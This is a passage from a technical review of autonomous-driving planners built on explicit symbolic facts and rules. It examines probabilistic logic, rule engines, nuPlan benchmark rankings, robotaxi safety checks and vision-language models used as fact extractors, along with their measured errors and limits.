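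The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Ten road users with three possible classes each give 59,049 combinations, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Yang and colleagues call their implementation of NeurASP a prototype that is "not highly scalable" because it lists all the answer sets. DeepProbLog instead compiles the logic into a circuit. According to *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025), its inference first produces a logical formula made up of alternative combinations of facts. NeurASP trained much faster than DeepProbLog on sums of handwritten digits, with almost the same accuracy, though Yang and colleagues expect the reverse on some other tasks.

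Wei and AbdAlmageed note that frameworks like DeepProbLog are rarely used for real-time planning in 3D. They chose a deterministic solver for their 2026 planner because its decisions can be formally verified. A deterministic solver always makes the same decision from the same facts, which helps in tracing a fault, but it doesn't make those facts any more certain.

### Weights attached to rules

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeAuto*, attach numbers to the rules instead. A multimodal language model proposes an action, and a Markov logic network checks it. In such a network each rule has a learned weight, and an outcome becomes more probable as the rules it satisfies gain weight:

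```
P(outcome) is proportional to exp(total weight of satisfied rules)
```

On BDD-X, one of two datasets in the study, this rule has the highest weight:

```
SolidRedLight(x) => not Accelerate(x) and not LeftPass(x)
                    and not Yield(x)
```

Other rules favour whatever the language model proposed. Suppose it proposes accelerating at a red light, and the only alternative is to stop. In this invented example, the red-light rule has a weight of 3 and the rule for following the proposal has a weight of 2. Stopping satisfies only the red-light rule and accelerating satisfies only the other, so stopping has a probability of e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73%. The system overrides the proposal and prompts the language model again.

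The object detector supplies the red light as a plain fact. If the detector misses the light, the red-light rule no longer applies, and the probability of accelerating rises from 27% to 88%. A small change in the detection score can therefore reverse the decision if it crosses the threshold, even though the network is probabilistic.

Averaging over both possibilities would remove the jump. If the light has a 0.58 chance of being red, the probability of accelerating is 53%. But SafeAuto selects the most probable action, so the car would still accelerate towards a light that is probably red. Preserving the detector's probability helps little unless the final choice also considers how harmful each possible mistake would be.

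In the tests, adding the logic check reduced rule violations from 5.90% to 4.50% on BDD-X and from 1.03% to 0.75% on the second dataset, DriveLM. DriveLM has only 685 test cases, so the improvement there is about two cases. The check also covers only part of safety, because its facts describe traffic lights, signs, lane lines and the car's own recent motion, but not pedestrians, cyclists or other vehicles. BDD-X has a predicate for pedestrian crossing signs, but none of the 35 rules uses it.

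Zhang and colleagues don't report how long the check takes. They call the inference efficient because it compares few outcomes, only 12 on DriveLM. But on BDD-X, the check also needs GPT-4o to turn the proposed action into predicates, and the first language model has to answer again after a correction. These model calls would probably take much longer than the inference.

### Degrees of truth

Probabilistic soft logic lets a statement have any truth value from 0 to 1. In *Plants Don't Walk on the Street* (2021), Adilova, Schulz and colleagues use it to correct a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street image. One of their rules, with the names shortened, is:

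```
0.899: signal(B) & close(A,B) & on_road(A) >> pedestrian(A)
```

Under one rule, which has a learned weight of 0.899, something on the road near a traffic signal is likely to be a pedestrian. To combine the rule's conditions, the logic adds their values and subtracts one for each "and". If the three conditions have values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the result is 2.4 - 2 = 0.4. The rule is satisfied if `pedestrian(A)` is at least 0.4. If it is 0.30, it falls short by 0.1, and the penalty is 0.899 × 0.1², or about 0.009. The program looks for the truth values with the lowest total penalty. Because the values for the three classes must add up to 1, raising `pedestrian` lowers the others.

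A truth value isn't always a probability. A value of 0.7 for `close(A,B)` can mean that the two objects are fairly close, even when there is no uncertainty about their distance. For `pedestrian(A)`, the same value comes from a network's score. The logic treats both numbers the same way, so an engineer can't read a result of 0.4 as a 40% chance and use it in the cost formula.

Adilova and colleagues tested the method on Audi's A2D2 driving dataset after adding artificial brightness, fog, frost and snow to the images. The network's average scores for the correct classes fell sharply as the corruption grew, while the scores from the rules barely changed. But the program took the objects' outlines from the annotations, which the corruption didn't affect, so the rules could correct an object's class but never had to detect the object in a corrupted image. The test set also had only about 20 pedestrians,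 compared with about 2,000 traffic signs. Brightness and snow raised the rules' scores for signs, because white is one of the colours the rules use to identify them.

The study does not report a running time, although the mathematical form of soft logic allows efficient optimisation. Adilova and colleagues suggest calibrating the network's scores as a further improvement.

### Intervals with room for "unknown"

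A single number can't distinguish a well-supported 0.5 from complete ignorance. Aditya, Mukherji and colleagues (2023), in *PyReason*, give every fact a lower and an upper bound instead. In their software [1,1] means true, [0,0] means false and [0,1] means unknown. Anything that nobody has stated starts as unknown, so there is no closed-world assumption. A rule for changing lanes could be:

```
change_left : [1,1]  <-  occupied(left_lane) : [0, 0.01]
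```

The rule applies only if the interval for `occupied(left_lane)` lies within [0, 0.01].

| Evidence about the left lane | `occupied(left_lane)` | Lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle with a score of 0.29 | [0.29, 1] | no |
| No detection and no measurement | [0, 1] | no |
| Measured free space | [0, 0.005] | yes |

If a camera gives [0.9, 1] and a lidar gives [0, 0.1] for the same fact, the intervals don't overlap. PyReason reports the contradiction and can reset the fact to [0, 1]. The reset is safe for the lane change but dangerous for a braking rule that requires at least 0.9, because it also removes the camera's evidence. The braking rule should instead apply unless the road is known to be free. PyReason also freezes the reset fact for the rest of the reasoning process, so a car would need to start a new process with each update.

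The user chooses how a rule combines its conditions. Aditya and colleagues list three well-known functions for this, each matching a different assumption about how errors coincide. The choice makes a large difference for long rules.

| Function | Five facts at 0.95 | Ten facts at 0.90 | Matching assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.90 | errors occur together |
| Product | 0.77 | 0.35 | errors are independent |
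| Łukasiewicz, as in soft logic | 0.75 | 0 | errors never coincide |

Aditya and colleagues tested PyReason on a network of Honda's suppliers and on a social network. On a server with 96 virtual processors, reasoning over 1,000 companies for two time steps took 0.36 seconds. With 10,000 companies and 15 steps, it took 12.3 seconds. A street has far fewer objects, but its facts change many times a second, so these times are a poor guide to how fast PyReason would run in a car. *Machine Learning Model Integration with Open World Temporal Logic for Process Automation* (2025) connects PyReason to machine-learning models for business processes rather than driving.

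### From "a sign" to "a stop sign"

The class hierarchy described earlier lets a rule use a general label when the exact class is uncertain. Kamale, Haesaert and Vasile (2022), in *Cautious Planning with Incremental Symbolic Perception*, apply the same idea to signs and traffic lights with a tree of facts. As the car approaches a stop sign, the facts become `sign_present`, `sign_red`, `sign_hexagonal` and finally `stop_sign`. (Real stop signs have eight sides.) The available actions become more decisive in parallel, from `attention` through `slow_down` and `prepare_to_stop` to `stop`. The final rule is:

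```
stop_sign => stop, and in the next step move
```

A program turns the tree and the traffic rules into a game between the car and its surroundings. It then searches for a strategy that obeys the rules however the surroundings behave, as long as the stated assumptions hold. The form of the rules lets this search run in polynomial time, whereas general temporal logic would need exponential time. The paper reports no measured running times.

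The tree can easily include probabilities, because the probability of a general fact is the sum of those below it. For object 17, a node for "pedestrian or cyclist" would have 0.62 + 0.30 = 0.92. Kamale and colleagues use such sums only to simulate what the car perceives, and their controller receives facts without probabilities.

One hundred simulated trials tested the car with a traffic light on a slippery road and a partly hidden yield sign. The comparison system used the same planner but reacted only once it had the exact information. The car with the tree consistently had more distance in which to react. The measure almost guarantees this result, because it counts the distance from the first partial information to the sign or light. The trials didn't measure how often the car slowed for something irrelevant.

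The method also assumes that detection is persistent, meaning that a fact, once set, stays set or becomes more specific. If the detector mistook a red advertisement for a sign, the controller could not retract `sign_red`.

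## How well do cars drive on stated facts, compared with learned representations?

Probabilities, intervals and fact trees preserve some of the detector's uncertainty, but only about properties that an engineer has named. A learned representation isn't limited to named properties, because training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until they help with the task.

With stated facts, as explained earlier, an engineer can trace a mistake to a false fact or a bad rule, and a lawyer can compare the rules with the statute. Moving to another country also gets easier, as Kothawade and colleagues point out, because engineers can write the local conventions as rules. (The perception networks still need retraining if the signs look different.)

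Learned features keep details that nobody thought to name. For example, someone pushing a bicycle may glance over their shoulder before stepping off the kerb. Wei and AbdAlmageed's eight-slot statement has no slot for a glance, but a network can use that detail if it helps predict the next second. The news site Teslarati reports a similar example from Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software. He said it is hard to hand-code rules for whether an animal on the road intends to cross or stay put.

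Learned features can also be trained directly for driving. When an end-to-end model plans a bad path, training works back from the error and adjusts every stage that contributed to it, including the layers that process the camera image. A fact with a cut-off prevents this error from reaching the detector. Suppose `near(17)` is true below 15 m and the detector reports 12.5 m when the true distance is 12 m. Both distances produce the same fact and therefore the same path, so the planning error can't be used to improve the distance estimate. NeurASP avoids this problem by passing probabilities through the rules, but this requires the extra computation described earlier.

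### What learned representations look like

A bird's-eye-view representation divides the ground around the car into cells and stores a list of learned numbers for each. A square of 100 by 100 metres with half-metre cells has 40,000 cells. At 256 numbers per cell, the representation holds about 10 million numbers, whereas a symbolic mapping with eight slots for each of 50 road users produces 400 values. Some planners use a simpler bird's-eye view, an image drawn from the list of detected objects and the map. Such an image can't show anything the detector missed.

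An occupancy grid divides space into small cubes and estimates whether each one is filled. Tesla presented its version in 2022. According to the trade site 42how, the older approach used a fixed rectangle for each class of object, which failed for overhanging obstacles and for objects outside the training data. An occupancy grid can mark the space a horse fills as occupied even if the vocabulary has no word for horses. Each cube has an assigned meaning, so the grid is partly a stated representation and could supply the `free_space` fact from the previous section.

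Such grids need a lot of computation because they also cover empty space. *GaussianFlowOcc* (Boeder, 2025) replaces the cubes with a smaller number of soft 3D blobs. The estimates can also be physically unrealistic, which is a problem for planning a path through them. *GaussRender* (Chambon, 2025) attributes this to training methods that don't penalise unrealistic spatial arrangements.

Vector encodings start from a list of objects. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe each road user by eight numbers: two for position, two for heading, two for velocity, and a length and width. A symbolic mapping starts with similar data, but the network applies no cut-offs and learns which road users and lanes matter to each other. Vectors have become more popular than drawn images for planning, although *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found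 no clear disadvantage for planners that use images.

End-to-end models can contain any of these forms, and their intermediate representations don't all have to be hidden. Understanding AI reports that EMMA, a research model from Waymo, takes camera data and outputs a path, a list of objects, and elements of the road map. An object list therefore doesn't show that a car drives on stated facts unless the planner uses only that list.

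### AUTO-DISCERN: 35 rules and no detector

AUTO-DISCERN, the 2021 system by Kothawade and colleagues, uses neural networks for perception and rules for every driving decision. Its 35 rules come from driving manuals, recorded drives and the researchers' own knowledge. Each action has default conditions and exceptions. For instance, moving left is an option if an obstacle the car can't drive over is within 20 metres in its lane, but an exception rules it out if the left lane isn't clear. The rules run on s(CASP), an ASP system that works backwards from a question and produces a proof of each answer.

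For the timing test, the researchers annotated frames from the KITTI recordings by hand. They list 24 frames, three from each of two scenes in each of four environments.

| Environment | Average time | Slowest frame | Distance at 10 m/s, slowest frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 413 ms | 873 ms | 8.7 m |
| Road | 285 ms | 635 ms | 6.4 m |
| Residential | 127 ms | 657 ms | 6.6 m |
| Campus | 106 ms | 469 ms | 4.7 m |

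The design takes one snapshot per second and allows about half a second for perception and half for reasoning. Six of the 24 frames took longer than the half second allowed. A faster processor would probably fix that, since the test ran on a laptop chip, but one snapshot per second would still be too few. If someone appears just after a snapshot, the next one comes almost a second later, and the decision takes about another second. In that time a car at 10 m/s travels about 20 m, which is more than the 18 m to the person with the bicycle in the earlier example.

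Because people wrote the facts, the test skipped the step from detector to fact, which also weakens the comparison with learned driving. Kothawade and colleagues report that AUTO-DISCERN made the correct decision in every case they tried where a learning-based system had failed. In one example, a Tesla doesn't merge right although its lane is ending, apparently because its cameras misread a reflection on a barrier. AUTO-DISCERN merges because one of its rules gives a distance sensor priority over the camera. But the Tesla's error was in perception, and AUTO-DISCERN was given a correct sensor reading. A false echo on the left would make the same rule propose a pointless move to the right.

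Kothawade and colleagues claim that the system's decisions "will always be correct, provided the system modeling and system inputs are correct". This is fair as a statement about logic, because the solver derives only what follows from the rules and facts. But nearly all the difficulty of driving lies in meeting those two conditions. Correct rules have to give the right action in every situation the car can meet, and no test on 24 frames could establish that the system's 35 rules do so.

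AUTO-DISCERN infers that a lane is clear when it has no evidence of an obstacle, so its input facts must be complete as well as true.

Rules can limit the effect of some false facts. If the detector reads a speed limit of 35 as 85, AUTO-DISCERN compares it with a reasonable speed for the surroundings and uses the lower of the two. With a reasonable city speed of 40, the error shrinks from 50 to 5. The rule doesn't help if the detector reads 85 as 35 on a motorway, because the false value is then the lower one, and the car drives slowly enough to obstruct traffic.

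### The Waterloo planner on public roads

Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada put a rule engine in a real car. Bouchard, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2024), in *A Rule-Based Behaviour Planner for Autonomous Driving*, describe how it works and what happened in 110 km of public traffic. The engine receives a scene as a list of objects, attributes and values. In their example the car approaches an intersection while a pedestrian is on the crosswalk:

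```
EgoApproaching      := Intersection
EgoAt               := undefined
EgoSpeed            := 35 km/h
RoadSpeedLimit      := 50 km/h
CrosswalkObstructed := True
RoadHasStopLine     := True
```

Three maneuver rules match. One applies to every scene and proposes driving at the speed limit of 50 km/h. Another proposes slowing to a halt at the end of the lane because the crosswalk is obstructed, and the third proposes slowing to a halt at the stop line. A fixed ranking keeps only the most conservative kind of maneuver, which removes the proposal to drive at the speed limit. The two remaining proposals differ only in where to stop. A second layer, the parameter rules, selects the stop line, because the rule for the end of the lane applies only if no other rule specifies the stop line. A separate planner then computes the path.

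Changing two lines shows how much the car's behavior depends on the mapping. If the road has no stop line and the detector misses the pedestrian, only the first rule matches and the car drives on at the speed limit. Setting `CrosswalkObstructed` to `undefined` gives the same result, because the crosswalk rule requires the value `True`. The format can represent missing information, but this protects the pedestrian only if someone writes a rule that tests for `undefined`.

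To build the rules, an expert labelled 683 scenes with the correct behaviour, and an algorithm generated rules that reproduce every label. The algorithm starts from a very general rule and adds conditions until the rule no longer gives wrong answers. This produced 330 maneuver rules and 16 parameter rules. Of the maneuver rules, 111 trigger an emergency stop, mostly to mark the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), and 63 of those only check that the facts are well formed. *Expert System and a Rule Set Development Method for Urban Behaviour Planning* (Bouchard, 2020), a thesis on the same road test, includes one of these checks, which stops the car if two vehicles are both marked as the one directly ahead. The pickup truck that Ramdhan and colleagues' detector reported as both a car and a truck could have triggered this rule.

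(Bouchard's thesis counts 75 rules and 685 tests. Many of the 75 contain several alternative sets of conditions, which probably explains most of the difference from 330.)

When the car behaves wrongly, the expert looks up the stored scenes that trigger the same rules, removes irrelevant details from the new scene, labels it and adds it to the collection. The algorithm then revises the rules until they produce the right label for every scene in the collection. A new repair therefore can't undo an earlier one on any stored scene, whereas retraining a neural network on a new example doesn't guarantee this. But the method is slow. Bouchard calls the expert's diagnosis a key bottleneck, and thresholds such as those for heading still needed adjusting with real-world data.

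The route included two-lane roads with parked cars, 108 passes through four-way intersections and 84 unprotected left turns. The rule engine could make up to 300 decisions a second, while the rest of the software typically ran at 10 cycles a second, so rules can be fast enough for a car. The safety driver intervened 58 times, or about once every 1.9 km.

About 64% of the interventions (37) happened in situations outside the operational design domain (ODD). Most involved things the system wasn't programmed to detect, such as animals, bicycles, three-wheelers and heavy vehicles. A rule about cyclists couldn't have helped, because the car had no facts about them.

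The other 36% or so were deadlocks. At some intersections the tracker couldn't distinguish a parked vehicle from a slow-moving one. A moving vehicle might have had the right to go first, so the cautious rules kept the car waiting. Bouchard's thesis attributes the interventions to noisy perception and the short range of the lidar, and none to wrong planning. But the rules seem partly responsible too. A human driver who is unsure about another car edges forward to see what it does, but the planner's seven maneuvers didn't include this. Wei and AbdAlmageed's vocabulary does include the speed `creep`.

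To save time, the engine in the thesis re-evaluates a rule only when one of the rule's inputs has changed, which cut the number of evaluations by more than two thirds on the road. When perception was noisy, values flickered and the engine's activity rose in repeated peaks. Bouchard suggests using these peaks to warn the safety driver that the facts have become unreliable.

Bouchard and colleagues compare their result with that of an end-to-end system that NVIDIA engineers described in 2016. Both systems reached about 98% autonomy on NVIDIA's measure, which counts six seconds of lost autonomy for each intervention. A car that needs an intervention every five and a half minutes, or about eleven an hour, still scores about 98%, because six seconds is 1.8% of that interval. Bouchard's team calls the comparison "not rigorous" because the tasks and ODDs differ, and NVIDIA's network controlled only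 the steering, so the comparison can't show which approach drives better.

### Rules that advise a neural planner

Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026) provide a more current test by adding ASP decisions to a modern end-to-end model and measuring the difference. A language model proposes rules, the Clingo solver picks a word for the action and another for the speed, and the planner converts both words into learned numbers. Some of these numbers shift the network's internal description of the path, and others change the starting speed in a physical model of the car. The network then adds its own correction, which is limited in size.

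The decision therefore influences the path but does not guarantee that the path will follow it. Formal verification covers only the solver's choice of words, not the path the network generates from them. Wei and AbdAlmageed do not describe any later check that the car actually stops when the solver chooses `emergency_stop`.

On nuScenes, extending MomAD reduced the average distance from the human driver's path from 0.60 m to 0.49 m and the collision rate from 0.09% to 0.07%. An ablation adds the components one at a time to show which ones improve the results.

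| Version | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| MomAD | 0.60 m | 0.09% |
| With the physical model only | 0.58 m | 0.11% |
| With ASP decisions only | 0.49 m | 0.11% |
| With both | 0.48 m | 0.08% |

The ASP decisions account for nearly all of the improvement in path error, but alone they didn't make the planned paths safer. The gain from combining the two is uncertain because each row comes from a single training run, and the full system's collision rate varied by about 0.01 percentage points between runs. SparseDrive, an older model without rules, also had a collision rate of 0.08%.

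The results were better on a subset of nuScenes with many turns, where the collision rate fell from 0.32% to 0.07%. Decisions other than `keep_lane` were about six times as common there as in the rest of the data, so the rules could help more often. On the full dataset, however, the collision rate at one second ahead rose from 0.01% to 0.03%. Wei and AbdAlmageed attribute this to a trade-off between a coherent plan and a quick reaction.

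nuScenes is an open-loop test. The model proposes a path for a recorded scene, and nobody reacts to it. In a closed-loop test the car follows its own plan and has to live with the consequences. On the 220 simulated routes of Bench2Drive, the system completed 21.8% successfully, against 18.1% for MomAD, or about 48 routes against 40. That is an improvement, but the car still failed on almost four routes in five.

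The language model is also slow. It needs about a second per frame, which the reported 10 frames per second exclude. In the closed-loop test, it refreshed its rules every 1.5 seconds of simulated time, while Clingo applied the latest rules to new facts ten times a second. If a pedestrian steps out, the facts include them almost at once, and the fixed safety rules can respond. But a car moving at 10 m/s may travel another 15 m before the language model supplies a rule for that situation.

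### Where rule-based planners rank

The fullest comparison of hand-written and learned planners comes from nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built from recorded drives. A planner controls one car throughout a scene, while the other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the car. Each scene is scored from 0 to 100, and a serious failure, such as causing a collision, reduces the score to zero.

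PDM-Closed, the best-known rule-based planner on nuPlan, finds the centreline of the lane to follow and proposes 15 paths by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions. It simulates each path, assuming that all other road users keep their present velocity, and scores it for traffic rules, progress and comfort. Then it picks the best path, or brakes hard if it expects a collision within two seconds. In 2023 its closed-loop score was 92–93, compared with 76–77 for the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple car-following formula. A version with a learned component won that year's nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the best closed-loop entry was still mostly rule-based, and learned planners needed extra processing to drive well.

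*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores. The last column shows results on interPlan, which modifies nuPlan scenes to include unusual situations such as crashed cars and jaywalkers.

| Planner | Type | nuPlan, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | rules | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | learned | 93.8 | not reported |
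| FlowDrive with post-processing | hybrid | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | hybrid | 94.2 | 54.1 |

PDM-Closed no longer leads on the standard test, but it scores within about two points of the best planner. GIGAFLOW beats it without hand-written rules. It was trained by driving against copies of itself in simulation, not on nuPlan's data. Every planner does badly on the unusual scenes.

The standard test may overstate how well PDM-Closed drives. *MDG* (2025) marks the planner as a method that uses prior knowledge of the scoring. The reactive traffic also follows IDM, the formula PDM-Closed uses to generate its proposals, so the planner meets cars that behave much as it does. Peng and colleagues replaced these cars with ones controlled by a neural network trained on real traffic. The table shows the results on a set of difficult scenes.

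| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |

The ranking reverses when the traffic is more lifelike. On randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed kept a small lead, scoring 90.6 against 88.5 for Diffusion Planner. The new test may favour learned planners, since its traffic imitates the same sort of human driving they were trained to imitate. Still, the rule-based planner's eight-point drop suggests that some of its success came from predictable traffic.

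Other weaknesses are specific to PDM-Closed rather than common to rule-based planners. It commits to a fixed route, and *RAD-LAD* (2026) points out that benchmarks of rare situations partly measure this design choice. The paper's rule-based planner, RAD, can change its route while driving and scores significantly higher than PDM-Closed and recent hybrids.

Each planner receives a map and a list of the surrounding road users with their positions, headings, speeds and sizes. The lists contain errors, but the simulator treats them as ground truth. If the original recording missed a motorcycle, it is missing from both the planner's input and the simulation, so the simulator can't register a collision with it. The omission doesn't lower the benchmark score, even though it could kill the rider on a real street. False detections do affect the score. Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 collisions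 that their system caused in 1,118 scenes and traced five to ghost or unstable objects in the data.

The learned planners in these tables also take explicit objects as input. nuPlan therefore compares hand-written and learned ways of using an object list, and doesn't test whether the list loses information that camera features would have kept. PDM-Closed uses measured distances and speeds throughout rather than facts like `near(17)`, so its scores are evidence for hand-written planning more than for symbolic mapping.

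Mosaic's result is more useful for deciding where rules belong. Mosaic runs PDM-Closed and FlowDrive side by side and rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds. It picks the higher-scoring path of those that pass, and if neither passes, the car brakes at 8 m/s². The combined system caused 16 collisions with this check and 40 without it. Each planner alone, using its original, weaker check, caused 25.

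Choosing between the two planners added little safety beyond the check, but it improved the driving. Mosaic scored 29.8 in the interPlan scenes with crashed cars, where each planner alone scored zero, but there were only ten such scenes. Both proposals failed the check in 0.12% of time steps, so the car seldom needed its emergency brake. A simple explicit test can therefore catch many of a learned planner's mistakes without taking over the driving, as long as the list includes the object the car needs to avoid.

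### What robotaxi companies disclose

Waymo's model combines learned features with explicit objects, as described in the first section. According to the company's 2025 account, the parts of the model exchange learned features, and training signals can pass through the whole model. Waymo uses the explicit output to check safety, run very large-scale simulations, and evaluate driving, which provides feedback for training. A diagram in Tsui's conference slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), shows objects and learned sensor features going together into the component that produces driving actions. An object with the wrong label can therefore still affect the car's path through the learned features, which isn't possible in a planner that receives only facts.

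In its 2026 post, Waymo argues against hand-picked facts and for letting data decide what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors". In the same post, it calls an independent check on every planned path non-negotiable. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they didn't meet its safety bar at the scale it operates at. Neither the interview nor the post gives figures for that comparison, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo promotes favour a company with its long head start.

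Axios lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among companies moving further towards end-to-end driving. Tesla replaced its older planning code with an end-to-end design after finding that "codifying human values was really difficult", as Elluswamy told an audience in October 2025. Tesla can still extract explicit information from the network. Teslarati describes a method that reconstructs the 3D scene in milliseconds to help interpret and test the model.

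Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a separate collision checker that can reject the main system's path. Unusually, this checker runs its own perception, as The Next Web (2026) reports. That addresses a weakness of checks like Mosaic's, which use the same object list as the planners and so can't detect an object missing from it. A second perception system helps only if it detects what the first one missed, and both may miss some hazards. According to a recall report to NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, Zoox's software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke.

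## Can a vision-language model supply the facts?

Object detectors usually have no class for heavy smoke, the hazard in Zoox's recall report, but a vision-language model (VLM) doesn't need one. Engineers can show it a camera image and ask whether there is heavy smoke ahead. If they ask a fixed list of such questions and turn the answers into facts, the VLM takes over the symbolic mapping.

### Asking instead of measuring

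The prompt defines each predicate and demands answers in a fixed format, which a short program parses into true-or-false values. For the person with the bicycle from earlier sections, the result might be:

```
pedestrian_present:  true
waiting_to_cross:    true
road_wet:            false
poor_visibility:     false
```

Adding a predicate to a VLM takes one more line in the prompt, whereas a detector needs many labelled examples of each new class. A VLM can also report things that boxes and tracks don't contain, such as the weather, and guess what someone intends to do.

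The drawback is that the answers have no geometric derivation. A mapping based on tracks asserts `right_of_lane(17)` because 2.5 m is more than 1.75 m, and an engineer can check both numbers or move the threshold. `waiting_to_cross: true` comes with no numbers at all. If the answer flickers from frame to frame, hysteresis can't help, because there is no measured value behind it. (Counting frames still works.)

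The list above also describes the whole image, not individual objects. When three people are in view, it doesn't identify which one is waiting, so a rule can't combine the answer with the speed of track 17.

### Highway Code rules as a training signal

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) uses extracted facts to train a driving model. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text like a VLM but also outputs controls. The model is built on Qwen3-VL-2B. It receives a front camera image, the car's own speed and other readings, and a navigation instruction, and it outputs throttle and steering. The rule system's facts determine the model's reward during training but are not part of its input.

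The team chose the predicates by hand from the UK Highway Code. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B with frozen weights, marks each predicate true or false for every image. Its prompt includes consistency conditions, for example that a road surface can have only one label and that anyone crossing the road also counts as a pedestrian being present. These conditions prevent contradictory labels, but the model can still label a wet road "dry".

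PyReason, which can store intervals but here receives plain true-or-false values, then derives the factors for three checks. The first two are formulas:

```
allowed speed   = min(layout, road users, weather, visibility)
needed distance = base distance × max(traffic, visibility, road, vehicle)
```

The speed check fails if the car exceeds the lowest of four limits, and the distance check fails if it is too close to the vehicle ahead. The distance formula uses only the largest multiplier, so fog on an icy road requires no more distance than the worse of the two conditions would alone.

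The third check, priority for vulnerable road users, requires the car to start slowing for people at certain crossings, or for pedestrians crossing a road the car is turning into. The person with the bicycle 18 m ahead wouldn't trigger it unless there were a crossing there.

The model is first trained to imitate an automated driver, using about 20,000 images recorded in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it proposes four actions for each image. A simple physical model projects each action forward, and the action scores +1 for each rule it satisfies, -1 for each rule it violates and 0 for each rule that doesn't apply. The reward is the average score over the rules that apply, plus a bonus of up to 0.05 for the share satisfied, minus a penalty for departing from the recorded action. Training makes an action more likely if its reward is above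 the average for the four.

On about 3,600 test images, the results were:

| | After imitation | Best variant after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following-distance score | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Priority score | -1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores run from -1, for a rule the model always violates, to 1, for one it never violates, so priority went from one extreme to the other. The automated driver in the recordings reacted to red lights and to obstacles ahead, which may explain why the model trained to imitate it hadn't learned to slow early for pedestrians. Following distance remained difficult because it also depends on what the vehicle ahead does. The choice of training algorithm made little difference, as the three variants passed 97.3 to 97.6% of the checks and each figure varied by about 0.5 points between runs.

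Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes, but their ablation only partly supports this. Removing the priority rule from the reward raised priority violations from 0 to 6.1%. Removing the speed rule instead raised them to 5.4%, even though the reward still included the priority rule.

On straight roads, the best variant also braked more, 38.7% of the time compared with about 30% for the other two, and its share of acceleration fell from about 10% to 4%. The model has no separate brake output, so "braking" presumably covers throttle values low enough to slow the car. Slowing down helps with all three checks, and the reward includes nothing for reaching the destination, so only the imitation penalty discourages the car from crawling. All the tests were offline, with the model proposing actions for recorded images, so they can't show whether the extra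 braking would hold up traffic.

### How a missed pedestrian improves the score

The same extracted facts determine the reward in training and the pass rate in testing. Suppose the car keeps to the allowed speed and distance but drives on towards someone at a zebra crossing. Before the imitation penalty, its reward is:

```
VLM reports the pedestrian:  (1 + 1 - 1)/3 + 0.05 × 2/3 = 0.37
VLM misses the pedestrian:   (1 + 1)/2     + 0.05 × 2/2 = 1.05
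```

If the VLM misses the pedestrian, the priority rule doesn't apply, the evaluation counts no violation, and the action gets a full score. In training, all four proposed actions are scored without this fact, so the rule doesn't train the model to prefer the one that slows down.

"Never violated" therefore covers only the images in which the VLM reported the facts that activate the rule. There can't have been many of these, because priority checks made up at most 7.07% of all checks: before reinforcement learning, the model failed every priority check, and its violations of all rules combined came to 7.07%.

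Researchers could use CARLA to measure how often the VLM is wrong, because the simulator has exact data on pedestrians, nearby vehicles and road conditions. Dagda and colleagues mention these data but report no comparison with the VLM's answers. One result suggests that the VLM made errors. Compliance with the speed rule on icy roads rose from 43.6% to 100%, although the description of the recordings mentions only clear and rainy weather. The VLM may have labelled wet roads as icy, in which case the model learned to slow down on roads that had no ice.

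### Measured errors on distance, direction and motion

Separate benchmarks give some idea of how often a VLM's answers about traffic are wrong. *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 4,303 questions about short driving videos from six cameras. The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the newest models and for people.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | People |
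|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative motion | 62.3 | 61.3 | 60.9 | 87.5 |
| Motion of an object | 65.4 | 52.9 | 63.8 | 80.3 |
| Tracking an object | 61.2 | 64.3 | 57.3 | 90.1 |
| Intention | 85.1 | 83.4 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| Planning | 94.0 | 93.9 | 86.5 | 95.9 |

All three models came out between November 2025 and April 2026, and their successors may do better. These three were much weaker than people at motion and tracking, which a conventional tracker measures directly. Two of them beat the human score on intention. Part of that lead may come from how the benchmark was made, because an AI model wrote the questions and reference answers and people then removed the faulty ones.

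Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is from the same family as the fact extractor in Dagda and colleagues' system but has about ten times as many parameters, scored 43.2 on relative motion and 42.3 on tracking. These scores are a reason not to ask such a model whether a cyclist is approaching. They aren't an error rate for the Highway Code predicates, because questions about wet roads or the presence of a pedestrian are easier than questions about motion and tracking.

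High planning scores don't imply correct facts, because advice such as "slow down and keep your distance" is good in most scenes, including ones the model has misread. ReCogDrive, a model specialised for driving, scored 97.8 on planning and 14.5 on relative motion. Liu, Peng and colleagues had selected the videos because the front view wasn't enough, but when they removed every camera except the front one, GPT-5.5 lost only 1.3 points overall and Gemini 3 Pro's planning score rose to 100.

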